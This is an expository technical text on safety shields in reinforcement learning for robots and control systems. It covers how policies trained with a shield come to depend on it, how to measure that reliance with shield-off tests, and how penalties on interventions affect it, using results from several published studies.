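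Recording the shield's action is a problem in on-policy learning because the policy didn't choose that action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) includes a PPO configuration that records the executed action with the probability the current policy gives it. Suppose the critic expects a return of 5 near a person, and the shield replaces "forward" with "brake". If the return is 6, the update makes "brake" more likely. If the return is 4, the update makes "brake" less likely and "forward" more likely, although choosing "forward" would have led to the same braking and the same return.

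When the learner records its own choices, the critic's errors in estimating a state's value are spread across all the actions and tend to cancel. Here they all affect "brake". The policy learns to brake if the critic underestimates the state's value, and to propose "forward" if the critic overestimates it. If the critic is accurate, the updates average to zero.

The learner can also record both actions. If it records the same outcome for "forward" and "brake", they remain tied. To break the tie, it has to record something worse for "forward", for example a penalty or an estimate of what would have happened without the shield. Hamilton and colleagues describe the estimate as an option for future work. It requires a model that can predict collisions, and that model's mistakes will carry over into the policy.

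Their study trained 880 agents, with ten runs per setting. They conclude that on-policy methods gained more than off-policy methods from training with a shield. They also conclude that such training always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on the shield, and that builders have to measure this dependence with the shield off.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, stores blocked and executed actions in separate buffers. Its shield is a classifier that learns from earlier failures. When the shield blocks an action, the learner stores that action with a penalty and draws another from the policy. The main policy trains with PPO on the executed actions only. An auxiliary policy trains on both buffers, and the main policy then learns to imitate it in the states where the shield blocked something. In the other states,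 the training is meant to leave the main policy unchanged.

This gives the policy a reason to avoid blocked actions even without the shield. However, if the policy proposes only actions that the shield classifies as unsafe, the shield executes the first one after a set number of tries. An unsafe action is therefore more likely to get through when the policy gives it a higher probability. For example, if "forward" is unsafe, the policy gives it a probability of 0.99, and the limit is ten tries, all ten proposals will be "forward" about 90% of the time, and the cart will drive on.

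### Masking

With a pre-shield, the policy never proposes an unsafe action, so there is no second action to record. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi^{S}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')}$$

where $S(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. The mask sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

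Suppose "forward" and "brake" are the only actions. The network gives each a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With scores of 3 and 1, the unmasked policy chooses "forward" with probability

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1} \approx 0.88$$

Near a person, the mask removes "forward", so the cart brakes with probability 1 regardless of the two actions' scores. Because changing the scores has no effect here, an on-policy learner gets no signal from this state about either action. After a million such encounters, the network may still give "forward" a probability of 88% and "brake" 12% when the mask is off. The probability of "forward" can even rise, because training in empty aisles changes the same weights.

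When several actions are safe, training adjusts their scores relative to one another. The masked action's score gets no signal from that state, so its unmasked probability changes only as a side effect. Similarly, an off-policy algorithm that considers only allowed actions never updates the value of "forward" near people, so when the mask is removed, the policy may rely on an estimate that was never trained for that situation.

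Masking can still make the task much easier to learn. Dey and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the shortest route to treasure takes four moves and passes a volcanic crater. A learner that falls into the crater a few times may settle for a safe route of eight moves. A shield that blocks the fatal move lets the learner find the short route, but the policy doesn't learn that the crater is dangerous.

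Shperberg and colleagues found something similar in a grid where stepping into lava gave a reward of −1,000 and reaching the goal gave 10. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move. A version that stored each fatal action in a table and masked it from then on learned the best route. Because the mask kept the agent from repeating fatal actions, the policy didn't have to avoid them by staying still.

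### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

Builders often worry that a shield will lower the return the policy can reach. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal one doesn't. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions in state $s$ that cannot take the system out of that set. A perfect, or least restrictive, filter meets two conditions:

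- whatever the policy proposes, the filter executes an action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$;
- if the proposed action is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the filter leaves it alone.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and doesn't change over time, that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that the dynamics and reward function are fixed, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that the spaces involved meet some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, training is safe from the first step, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, given the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. The best policy in the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe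 policy when it runs through the filter.

The proof compares two equations. The best achievable value in the filtered process satisfies

$$V(s) = \sup_{a}\Bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, covers all actions, safe or not. By the first condition, every executed action $\phi(s,a)$ is safe. By the second, every safe action is among the executed ones, since the filter leaves it alone. Searching over all proposals therefore amounts to searching over the safe actions:

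$$V(s) = \sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

This is the equation for the best safe policy. Discounting gives it only one solution, so the two best values are equal. A trained policy also earns the same reward in both settings, because proposing an action and letting the filter change it produces the same states and rewards as choosing the executed action directly.

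The theorem applies to the policy and the filter together, not to the policy alone. If braking is the best safe action near a person, a policy that proposes "forward" there is also optimal in the filtered process. If this holds in 20 states and the cart has only these two actions, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally good ways to choose a fixed proposal for each of those states. Only one of them brakes in all 20 without the filter, and the theorem gives no reason to favour it.

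It also matters that the filter is least restrictive. If a shield forbids some safe actions, the learner still has a well-defined problem, but its best policy is only the best one the shield allows. The theorem also assumes fixed dynamics, so it stops applying if the workers change how they walk once they get used to the cart.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car, using two learned approximations of a perfect filter and five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. Training with this filter produced no violations. The other filter used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe. Training with it produced some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered SAC learner whose episodes ended at the first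 violation. The filtered policies achieved returns at least as high as those of CPO and the unfiltered learner. These results support the claim that a good filter need not reduce the return, at least on tasks where stopping is always safe.

### When a policy gains from interventions

Proposing a blocked action can even be better than proposing its replacement. In the example with the speed cap of 0.5 metres per second, suppose that return rises with the speed the cart actually drives. Policies usually add random noise to their actions to explore. If the cart's proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, half of them fall below the cap, and the average executed speed is 0.46. With a mean of 0.7, nearly all of them exceed the cap, and the average executed speed is 0.499.

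The second policy has the higher return because the shield removes its noise. Training therefore pushes the mean above the cap, with a force proportional to the share of proposals still below it. Reducing the noise would also work, but some algorithms, including SAC, are designed to keep it. With the shield off, the second policy would break the speed limit on 98% of steps near people.

A shield may also control the system better than a half-trained policy does. If the shield's replacement action is good and interventions carry no penalty, the policy gets more reward by proposing an unsafe action than by proposing its own safe but poor one.

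*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what a shield contributes, although it needs careful reading. The agents control simulated systems such as an inverted pendulum. At each step, an agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save communication and earn more reward, but the system may drift too far. If the shield predicts too much drift, a conventional backup controller takes over for one step at the shortest interval.

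The experiments also included agents trained without the shield. The table gives the interval for the best policy saved in each training run, averaged over three runs.

| System | Interval with shield | Interval without shield | Steps on which the shield acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

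The intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with the shield. But the shield rarely intervened on the trained policies, so constant correction doesn't explain the difference. Each intervention also subtracted 100 from the reward. On the pendulum, the reward for a step was at most 10, so one intervention cancelled the reward from at least ten steps.

A better explanation is that the shield let agents try long intervals in training without losing control, and they learned which ones were safe. The experiment can't confirm this, because removing the shield also removed the penalty. On a more complex quadrotor, in a single training run, the interval was about 0.31 seconds without the shield and 0.302 with it.

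A different ablation produced the study's most striking figure. Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.40 seconds and let the agent learn only the control input. The shield then acted on 80.6% of steps, and the average interval fell to 0.118 seconds, compared with 0.396 for an agent that chose its own intervals. The average follows from the mixture of long steps and short backup steps:

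$$0.806 \times 0.05 + 0.194 \times 0.40 \approx 0.118$$

They conclude that the system had in effect become the backup controller, regardless of what the agent learned. That is a fair description when counting steps, since there were about four quick corrections for each long action. But the agent's own inputs were in force for about two thirds of the run time.

This agent relied heavily on the shield but didn't benefit from doing so. It was penalized on four steps out of five and ended with much shorter intervals than the unrestricted agent. It probably couldn't avoid the interventions, because 0.40 seconds is too long to hold an input when the pendulum starts to fall. A conventional controller with a fixed interval of about that length lost control within a few seconds.

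The algorithm also mattered. On the pendulum, PPO agents that tried longer intervals triggered the shield on 45% to 80% of steps despite the penalty, and those that never triggered it stayed at the shortest interval. SAC agents almost never triggered it. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods such as SAC learn more from rare, large penalties because they can replay them. But on-policy methods such as PPO had gained more from shielded training in the experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, so neither kind is better in general.

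A low intervention rate can also depend on the test conditions. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the pendulum's mass by 30% without retraining the policy, the shield went from almost never acting to acting on about 30% of steps, and the average interval fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. The pendulum stayed up in all 100 test episodes.

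## Testing the policy with the shield switched off

A policy that relies on its shield can produce the same log of executed actions as one that doesn't. The intervention rate helps tell them apart, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the interventions. One correction in 1,000 steps might prevent a fatal collision, while 100 corrections might only stop a cart from driving slightly too fast. To find out, builders have to run the policy with the shield off, usually in a simulator.

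### The four-way test

Developers train one group of policies with the shield and another without it, then test every policy with the shield on and with it off. A good shield improves almost any imperfect policy, so a drop in performance when the shield is switched off doesn't prove that shielded training caused the weakness. The group trained without the shield serves as a control for this.

For each policy, the reliance gap is

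$$G = M_{\text{on}} - M_{\text{off}}$$

where $M$ is a measure of performance, such as return or the share of successful episodes, with the shield on or off. For violations, the builders subtract the other way round, so that a positive gap always means the policy did better with the shield. Subtracting the control group's average gap from the shield-trained group's gives an estimate of how much reliance the shielded training added.

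Builders should record return, task success, violations and interventions separately, because a single measure can hide a policy's reliance on the shield. Suppose the warehouse cart has learned to drive straight at people and let the shield brake. With the shield off, it no longer loses time braking, so in a simulator that lets an episode continue after a collision, it delivers more parcels than before. Its gap in deliveries is negative, and only the collision count shows the problem. In the runs without the shield, builders can leave the shield's checks running without letting it act, and count how often it would have intervened.

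Both groups need the same reward, starting states, tuning effort and number of training steps. Steps are a fairer unit than episodes because shielded episodes tend to last longer. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found cases where only the safe method had easier starting states or tuned settings. After they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

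The policies should not learn during the tests, and each should start from the same states with and without the shield. Each group needs several training runs because one run may produce a policy that can manage without the shield while another, with identical settings, does not.

### Two-player Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran all four combinations on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learner controlled one snake and an already trained agent controlled the other.

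The shield was probabilistic and acted at crossings. It blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1% over the next few steps. If every corridor exceeded 1%, it allowed only the safest.

Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent with a reward that encouraged risk: 100 for winning by either method, 10 for an apple, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. They trained it with and without the shield. They also trained two versions with an "informed shield", which gave the learner a reward of −100 for every action it blocked. One informed shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the other blocked only those above 50%. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

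| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Reliance gap | Average reward with shield | Average reward without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 | 96.0 | 78.1 |
| Shield (1%) | 906 | 698 | 208 | 93.3 | 39.1 |
| Informed shield (1%) | 919 | 776 | 143 | 97.5 | 60.3 |
| Informed shield (50%) | 925 | 741 | 184 | 96.9 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the four agents are hard to tell apart because each win count has a standard error of about 9 games. The shield prevented all losses by collision, so the agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, the agent trained under the ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one.

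The control agent also did better with the shield, by 43 games. Subtracting this from 208 leaves 165 games in 1,000 as the estimated effect of shielded training. That is far more than chance in the games could produce, but the table has only one result for each kind of training, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs.

Könighofer and colleagues also noticed that, unlike the unshielded agent, all three shielded agents concentrated during training on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples at a safe distance. The reward encouraged all four agents to cut off the opponent, but this requires getting close, which the shield made much safer. The shield-trained agents may therefore have been vulnerable with the shield off both because they hadn't learned which moves cause a crash and because training had led them to go where such moves are common.

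Penalizing blocked actions reduced the gap by about a third with the strict shield and by less with the permissive one. In the permissive case, the shield also changed between training and testing, because the tests used the stricter setting. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they fell on actions that might lead to a collision later. By contrast, an unshielded learner that makes the last wrong move crashes at once and loses 100.

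They repeated the experiment with a more cautious agent, which received a reward of 30 for each apple and none for cutting off the opponent. Every 10,000 training steps, they paused to play 1,000 games without a shield. Again, the agent trained without a shield earned more reward and had fewer collisions than the shield-trained agents. This time, though, the agent trained with the strict informed shield had far fewer collisions than those trained with the other two shields, perhaps because the reward gave it less reason to go near the other snake.

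An experiment with a much simpler learner, whose only information was the distance to the next apple, seems to favour shielded training. The learner won 96 of 100 games after training with the shield and 54 after training without it. Könighofer and colleagues write that they played these games "keeping the shield in place". If both agents had the shield, training with it produced a policy better suited to working with it. If only the shield-trained agent had it, the 42-game difference combines the effect of training with the effect of the shield itself.

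Even on the first reading, the learner's limitations may explain the result. This agent couldn't see the other snake, so it couldn't learn to avoid it, and crashes in unshielded training would mainly have disturbed its estimate of how useful it is to approach an apple. The more capable agents did see the other snake, and training with the shield gave them no clear advantage when they were tested with it on.

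Other work gives better reasons to train with the shield that the deployed system will use. Oh and colleagues prove that training with an ideal filter can produce the best safe behaviour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that its robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. If a system will always have its shield, its builders should compare policies with the shield on. Results with the shield off matter if the builders expect the policy to cope when the shield fails.

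### Run time assurance on a pendulum and a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger test, training 880 agents with PPO or SAC on three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions, and docking in three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft must come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it approaches. They call a shield that corrects proposed actions "run time assurance".

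The docking experiments used four kinds of shield. A simplex shield switches to a backup controller when the proposed action would be unsafe, while an active set invariance filter (ASIF) changes the action as little as possible. Either can be explicit, using a set of safe states that the designers worked out beforehand, or implicit, simulating the backup controller to check whether the system would stay safe.

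There were five training configurations, two without a shield and three with one. Every group contained ten agents with different random seeds, and each finished agent took 100 tests with the shield and 100 without. For PPO in two dimensions with the implicit simplex shield, the averages were:

| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield | Steps with an intervention, shield on | Steps over the speed limit, shield off |
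|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No shield, speeding penalised | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Shield | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Shield, interventions penalised | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Shield, learner records the executed action | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues call reliance "dependence" and identify it by a large drop in return and success when the shield is off. The agents trained with a shield but no penalty fit this description, with a reliance gap of 58 percentage points.

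Their control group contradicts their further claim that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a shield. Agents trained without a shield or a penalty for speeding lost 47 points when the shield was switched off. Nothing in their training had taught them the speed limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, warns that this can happen when builders train an agent normally and add a filter only at deployment. In Snake, by contrast, the control agent learned to avoid collisions because crashes reduced its reward.

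Shielded training therefore accounts for about 11 of the 58 points, and those 11 may be noise. For each of the four shields, Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group of ten two-dimensional PPO agents with no shield and a penalty for speeding. As described, these groups were repeats of the same experiment, but their success rates with the shield off were 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%. A difference of 10 or 20 points between group averages is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

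The kind of shield also mattered. The next table gives the PPO results in two dimensions for agents trained with each one.

| Shield | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield | Steps over the speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
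| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit ASIF | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit ASIF | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit ASIF | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

The agents trained with the explicit simplex shield and no penalty docked successfully at almost the same rate with the shield off as with it on. With the shield off, episodes averaged 230 steps, compared with 349 with it on, and the agents exceeded the speed limit on 155 of those 230 steps. A builder who tested only for docking would have wrongly concluded that the agents didn't depend on the shield.

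Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex shield for training agents that don't come to depend on it. They argue that a simplex shield waits until the last moment to intervene, which lets the agent explore more. Another possible reason is that this shield evidently let agents exceed the speed limit. With it on, agents trained without a penalty had an average return of about −22, and only repeated penalties for speeding could lower it that far.

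The penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step, but the penalty for an intervention was only 0.001. With the other three shields, agents trained with penalties needed between 108 and 205 interventions per episode and still had a positive return. Triggering the explicit simplex shield led to much larger penalties because it let some speeding through. If this explanation is right, the agents learned to manage without that shield because it enforced the limit poorly, but the study doesn't test this.

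In three dimensions, agents trained with the intervention penalty relied little on three of the four shields. Without the shield, agents trained with those three docked in 89% to 93% of episodes and exceeded the limit on one to six steps per episode.

The fourth, the implicit ASIF, seems to have failed. It intervened on almost every step, and three groups of PPO agents with different training configurations ended with exactly the same average return, −10.4772, so the policy no longer affected the outcome. Success was 3% with the shield and 0% without it, so the gap was small even though the agents rarely succeeded in either condition. Agents trained without a shield, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 3% of episodes with this shield on and 80% with it off, and a large negative gap like this means the shield needs repair.

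Most agents learned to balance the pendulum with the shield off. The exception was PPO when the learner recorded the executed action, the case described earlier as a problem for on-policy learning. With the shield on, these PPO agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, and the shield intervened on about 28 of those steps. With the shield off, they kept it within the allowed angle for an average of 65 steps.

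Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence on the shield was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results don't support this well, because the SAC agents rarely docked even with the shield on, so their success rate had little room to fall. Their returns did fall. In two dimensions, the return of SAC agents trained with the implicit simplex shield and no penalty fell from 0.5 with the shield to −49 without it, and they broke the speed limit on 357 steps per episode. The return of the control, which had not trained with the shield, fell from 0.4 to −37, so here too most of the drop would have happened without shielded training.

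Whether a particular agent became dependent on the shield was partly chance. Hamilton and colleagues say that not every agent in an affected group became dependent, and they cite the large standard deviations as evidence. The standard deviation of return can support this, but the standard deviation of success can't, because when each test either succeeds or fails, a success rate of 34% always has a standard deviation of 0.47. The group could contain ten agents that dock a third of the time, or three that nearly always dock and seven that nearly never do. Telling these cases apart requires separate results for each agent.

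### Newer tests with barrier-function filters

More recent studies use filters based on a control barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. For a robot near an obstacle, it might be the distance between them. The filter changes the proposed action only as much as needed to limit how fast this number falls, and the limit gets stricter as the number approaches zero.

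Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They used PPO with a filter, with a penalty for proposals that break the filter's rule, with both and with neither. These are the success rates over 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
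| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Policies trained with the filter but no penalty scored 60 points apart when tested with the filter on and off. With the filter off, they did worse than policies trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, which agrees with the Snake result. Yang and colleagues didn't turn the filter on to test the policies from the two kinds of training that didn't use it, so there is no control gap to subtract from the 60 points.

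Adding the penalty reduced the gap to 6 points, a much larger reduction than in Snake. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, since the policy trained with only the penalty did nearly as well without the filter. Training with both had a clearer advantage over the penalty alone when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%).

In Yang and colleagues' test of the combined method, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, although they present the method as a way to run robots safely without one. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot in a similar way and also removes the filter at deployment, states that the unfiltered policy doesn't inherit the filter's ideal guarantee.

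A test with several robots produced an even larger failure. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) used SAC with a safety filter to train three simulated robots to cross a space containing four obstacles, then removed the filter and ran 100 episodes for each of three seeds. At least one collision occurred in 98.3% of the episodes. The robots still reached every goal, so a test of task success alone would have missed their reliance on the filter.

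### What a small gap leaves open

A small gap between results with and without the shield shows that the policy didn't need the shield in the states the test reached, but the policy may not have learned a general rule for staying safe.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested their policies, without retraining, in a space with sixteen robots and two obstacles. One policy came from implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions and so doesn't overvalue the ones the filter blocked. With the filter off, this policy had collisions in 8% of episodes with three robots and in every episode with sixteen. The researchers attribute these collisions to the filter, which had kept crowded near-collisions out of the training data.

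A simpler effect may also contribute. Three robots form 3 pairs and sixteen form 120, which is 40 times as many chances for two of them to meet. If every pair had the same independent chance of colliding, a rate of 8% would become

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{40} \approx 96\%$$

without any loss of skill in the new setting. This is only a rough estimate, because it ignores obstacles and the details of the routes, but it means the jump from 8% to 100% isn't clear evidence that unfamiliar states caused the failure.

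The same calculation shows how a test can miss a small risk. Gadipudi and colleagues' full method also trains the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. With this method, three robots had no collisions in 300 episodes, but sixteen robots had collisions in 7% of episodes. If each pair of robots is equally likely to collide, 7% with sixteen robots corresponds to about 0.18% with three. At that rate, a test of 300 episodes would more likely than not contain no collisions.

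Averages can hide rare failures too. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum experiment, SAC agents trained with a shield and no penalty had an average return of 983.9 with the shield on and 982.8 with it off. Without the shield, their episodes lasted an average of 199.807 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.1. This is consistent with 999 complete episodes and one in which the pendulum fell after about seven steps. If the pendulum were a cart near a person, that one failure would matter more than all the other episodes, but it would be easy to overlook in a return gap of about one unit.

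Gadipudi and colleagues' theory states how far a safety check can carry over to deployment. For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, and which start in the filter's safe set, they prove that at each step

$$P(\text{collision}) \;\le\; \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

for any given obstacle, wall or pair of robots. Here $\nu$ is the amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's rule, and the average is over the states in the check. The filter's safety margin is $\rho$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it lets a robot approach that margin. The number $C$ limits how much more often the deployed robots visit any group of states than the check did. If $C$ is 10, the bound is ten times weaker than if it is 1. If the robots enter a region that the check never sampled, no finite $C$ works and the bound gives no protection.

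Builders can calculate $\nu$ for a single state without running an episode. For the warehouse cart, they could set up thousands of situations in which it approaches a person at different speeds and distances, and compare each action the policy proposes with the shield's rule. They can also start episodes without the shield from these situations and from stored states in which the shield intervened. An ordinary test that starts in an empty aisle may end before the cart gets into serious difficulty.

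Builders should then repeat the four-way test under changed conditions, such as a heavier load, a delayed sensor or more people in the aisles. Haroon and colleagues showed with a lighter pendulum that a policy may rarely need its shield on the original hardware but need it often when the hardware changes.

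## Keeping the shield, phasing it out or penalising its interventions

Once the cart's builders know how much the policy relies on its shield, they can keep the shield for the life of the cart and accept the reliance, or withdraw it gradually during training so that the policy learns to drive alone. In either case, they can also reduce the reward each time the shield intervenes.

### How a penalty breaks the tie

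Near a person, proposing "forward" and proposing "brake" were both worth 5, because the shield replaced "forward" with "brake". With a penalty of 0.1 per intervention, "forward" is worth 4.9 and "brake" is still worth 5, so the learner has an incentive to propose "brake".

The same argument applies to any blocked action. If the policy proposes the shield's replacement action itself, the outcome is the same and there is no penalty. In theory, the best policy therefore never triggers the shield, however small the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) make this argument in *Safety Filtering While Training*, but warn that in practice the result depends on the size of the penalty and there is no guarantee that the policy will always propose safe actions.

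One reason is that returns are noisy. Suppose returns from that state have a standard deviation of 3. To measure a difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, the learner has to try each action about 7,200 times. With a penalty of 1, it gets the same relative precision from 72 tries of each. Meanwhile, training in empty aisles keeps making the same network more likely to choose "forward".

The policy may also gain something from the intervention. In the example with a speed cap of 0.5 metres per second near people, the cart drove faster on average if it aimed above the cap, because the shield then removed its exploration noise. Suppose the reward for each step is the speed actually driven, minus a weight times the square of the excess over the cap. If the noise keeps a standard deviation of 0.1, the best policies are as follows:

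| Penalty weight | Average speed proposed | Average speed driven, shield on | Steps over the cap, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises without limit | approaches 0.50 | approaches 100% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 10% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the cart still aims above the cap, and with a weight of 100 it drives a quarter slower. If the builders switch off the noise at deployment, the policy always proposes its average speed. Without the shield, the weight-1 policy would then break the cap on every step near people, while the weight-10 policy would never break it there. The change happens at a weight of about 6, which would be hard to guess in advance.

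### Choosing the penalty

The simplest penalty is a constant for each intervention. With the speed cap, a proposal of 0.6 metres per second receives the same penalty as a proposal of 3. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction, which is 0.01 for the first proposal and 6.25 for the second. But the size of a correction doesn't measure the harm it prevents. If the shield turns the wheel by two degrees to keep the cart off somebody's foot, the squared penalty is tiny.

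Yang and colleagues, whose penalty cut their navigation robot's reliance gap from 60 points to 6, add two terms. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the filter's rule. The second is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{proposed}} - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

where $v$ is velocity. This term can't fall below −1, and they argue that the limit keeps it from destabilising training. But in the navigation task they multiplied both terms by 100 and set $\sigma$ to 0.5, while a full-speed step towards the goal earned 20. A correction of 0.25 then costs about 22 from the second term alone, which is more than the step can earn. The first term has no lower limit.

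The mistake that leads to an intervention can come well before the blocked proposal, as when the cart enters an aisle too fast and the shield brakes two seconds later. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands in which a person rather than a shield intervenes, also penalises the steps just before each intervention, with the largest penalty on the last of them. It sets the penalty relative to the task reward and applies it only to the first few interventions in an episode, so that the total can't outweigh the reward for success. The drawback is that any further interventions in that episode carry no penalty.

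A penalty that teaches the policy to avoid interventions can still be too large. Suppose the busy aisle saves the cart time worth 2 units of return, but people step out from behind shelves and cause an average of 0.5 interventions per trip, however carefully it drives. If the penalty for each intervention is above 4, the cart stops using the aisle. An overcautious shield makes this worse because the policy also learns to avoid the safe actions that the shield blocks, and it may keep avoiding them after the builders remove the shield.

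*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows the same trade-off on a simulated running robot. Larger penalties made the agent safe earlier in training and made the deployed policy safer, but lowered its return. When the intervention rule used a model to predict ahead, any penalty above zero made the policy safe. This didn't hold for a simpler hand-written rule, so a penalty that works with one shield may fail with another.

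### The quadrotor study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested penalty weights on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of the 250 steps it earned a reward of up to 1, depending on its distance from the reference path, so the maximum return was 250.

Their shield was a model predictive safety filter. It uses a model of the drone to check whether a safe sequence of actions would still exist after the proposed action. If not, it makes the smallest change to the action that restores one. The filter-trained policies had a penalty on the squared correction during training, and they started each episode in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The comparison policies trained without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each step that violated a constraint and some without that penalty. Every setting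 used PPO and five training runs, and the tests used 100 starting points.

The returns in the table exclude all penalties. The last column, measured with the filter on, shows how abruptly the rotor commands changed.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
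| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

A builder who compared returns only with the filter on would choose a penalty weight of 1. With the filter off, that policy earned 31.2 and could barely do the task. Its reliance gap, the return with the filter minus the return without it, was 183 points, while the policies trained with neither filter nor penalty did 22 points better without the filter. A weight of 10 closed the gap in average return and lowered the return with the filter on by 3.4 points, or 1.6%.

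The average was 210.7 both with and without the filter, but the spread was 14 with it and 50 without it. If those figures are standard deviations, a spread of 50 could mean that about one flight in twenty earned almost nothing and the rest earned about 222. It could also mean that four training runs averaged 235 and one averaged 115. Either way, some flights went much worse without the filter and others went better.

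Return was also a poor guide to whether policies in this task stayed safe without the filter. Larger penalties led to fewer violations, but every group of policies violated the constraints once the filter was off, including the group trained with a weight of 100. Part of the reason is that a policy without the filter could earn more reward by breaking the constraints. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the extent of the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave the permitted area. The path also has an amplitude of 2 metres along its longest dimension. If the motion is sinusoidal, this requires a peak speed of about 2.5 metres per second, above the limit of 2.

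### Chattering

A policy that keeps proposing actions its shield blocks can make the system jerky. For example, a cart may repeatedly accelerate towards a person until the shield brakes it. Engineers call this chattering. It wastes energy, wears out the brakes and makes the cart hard for people to predict, even when the cart never breaks a safety rule.

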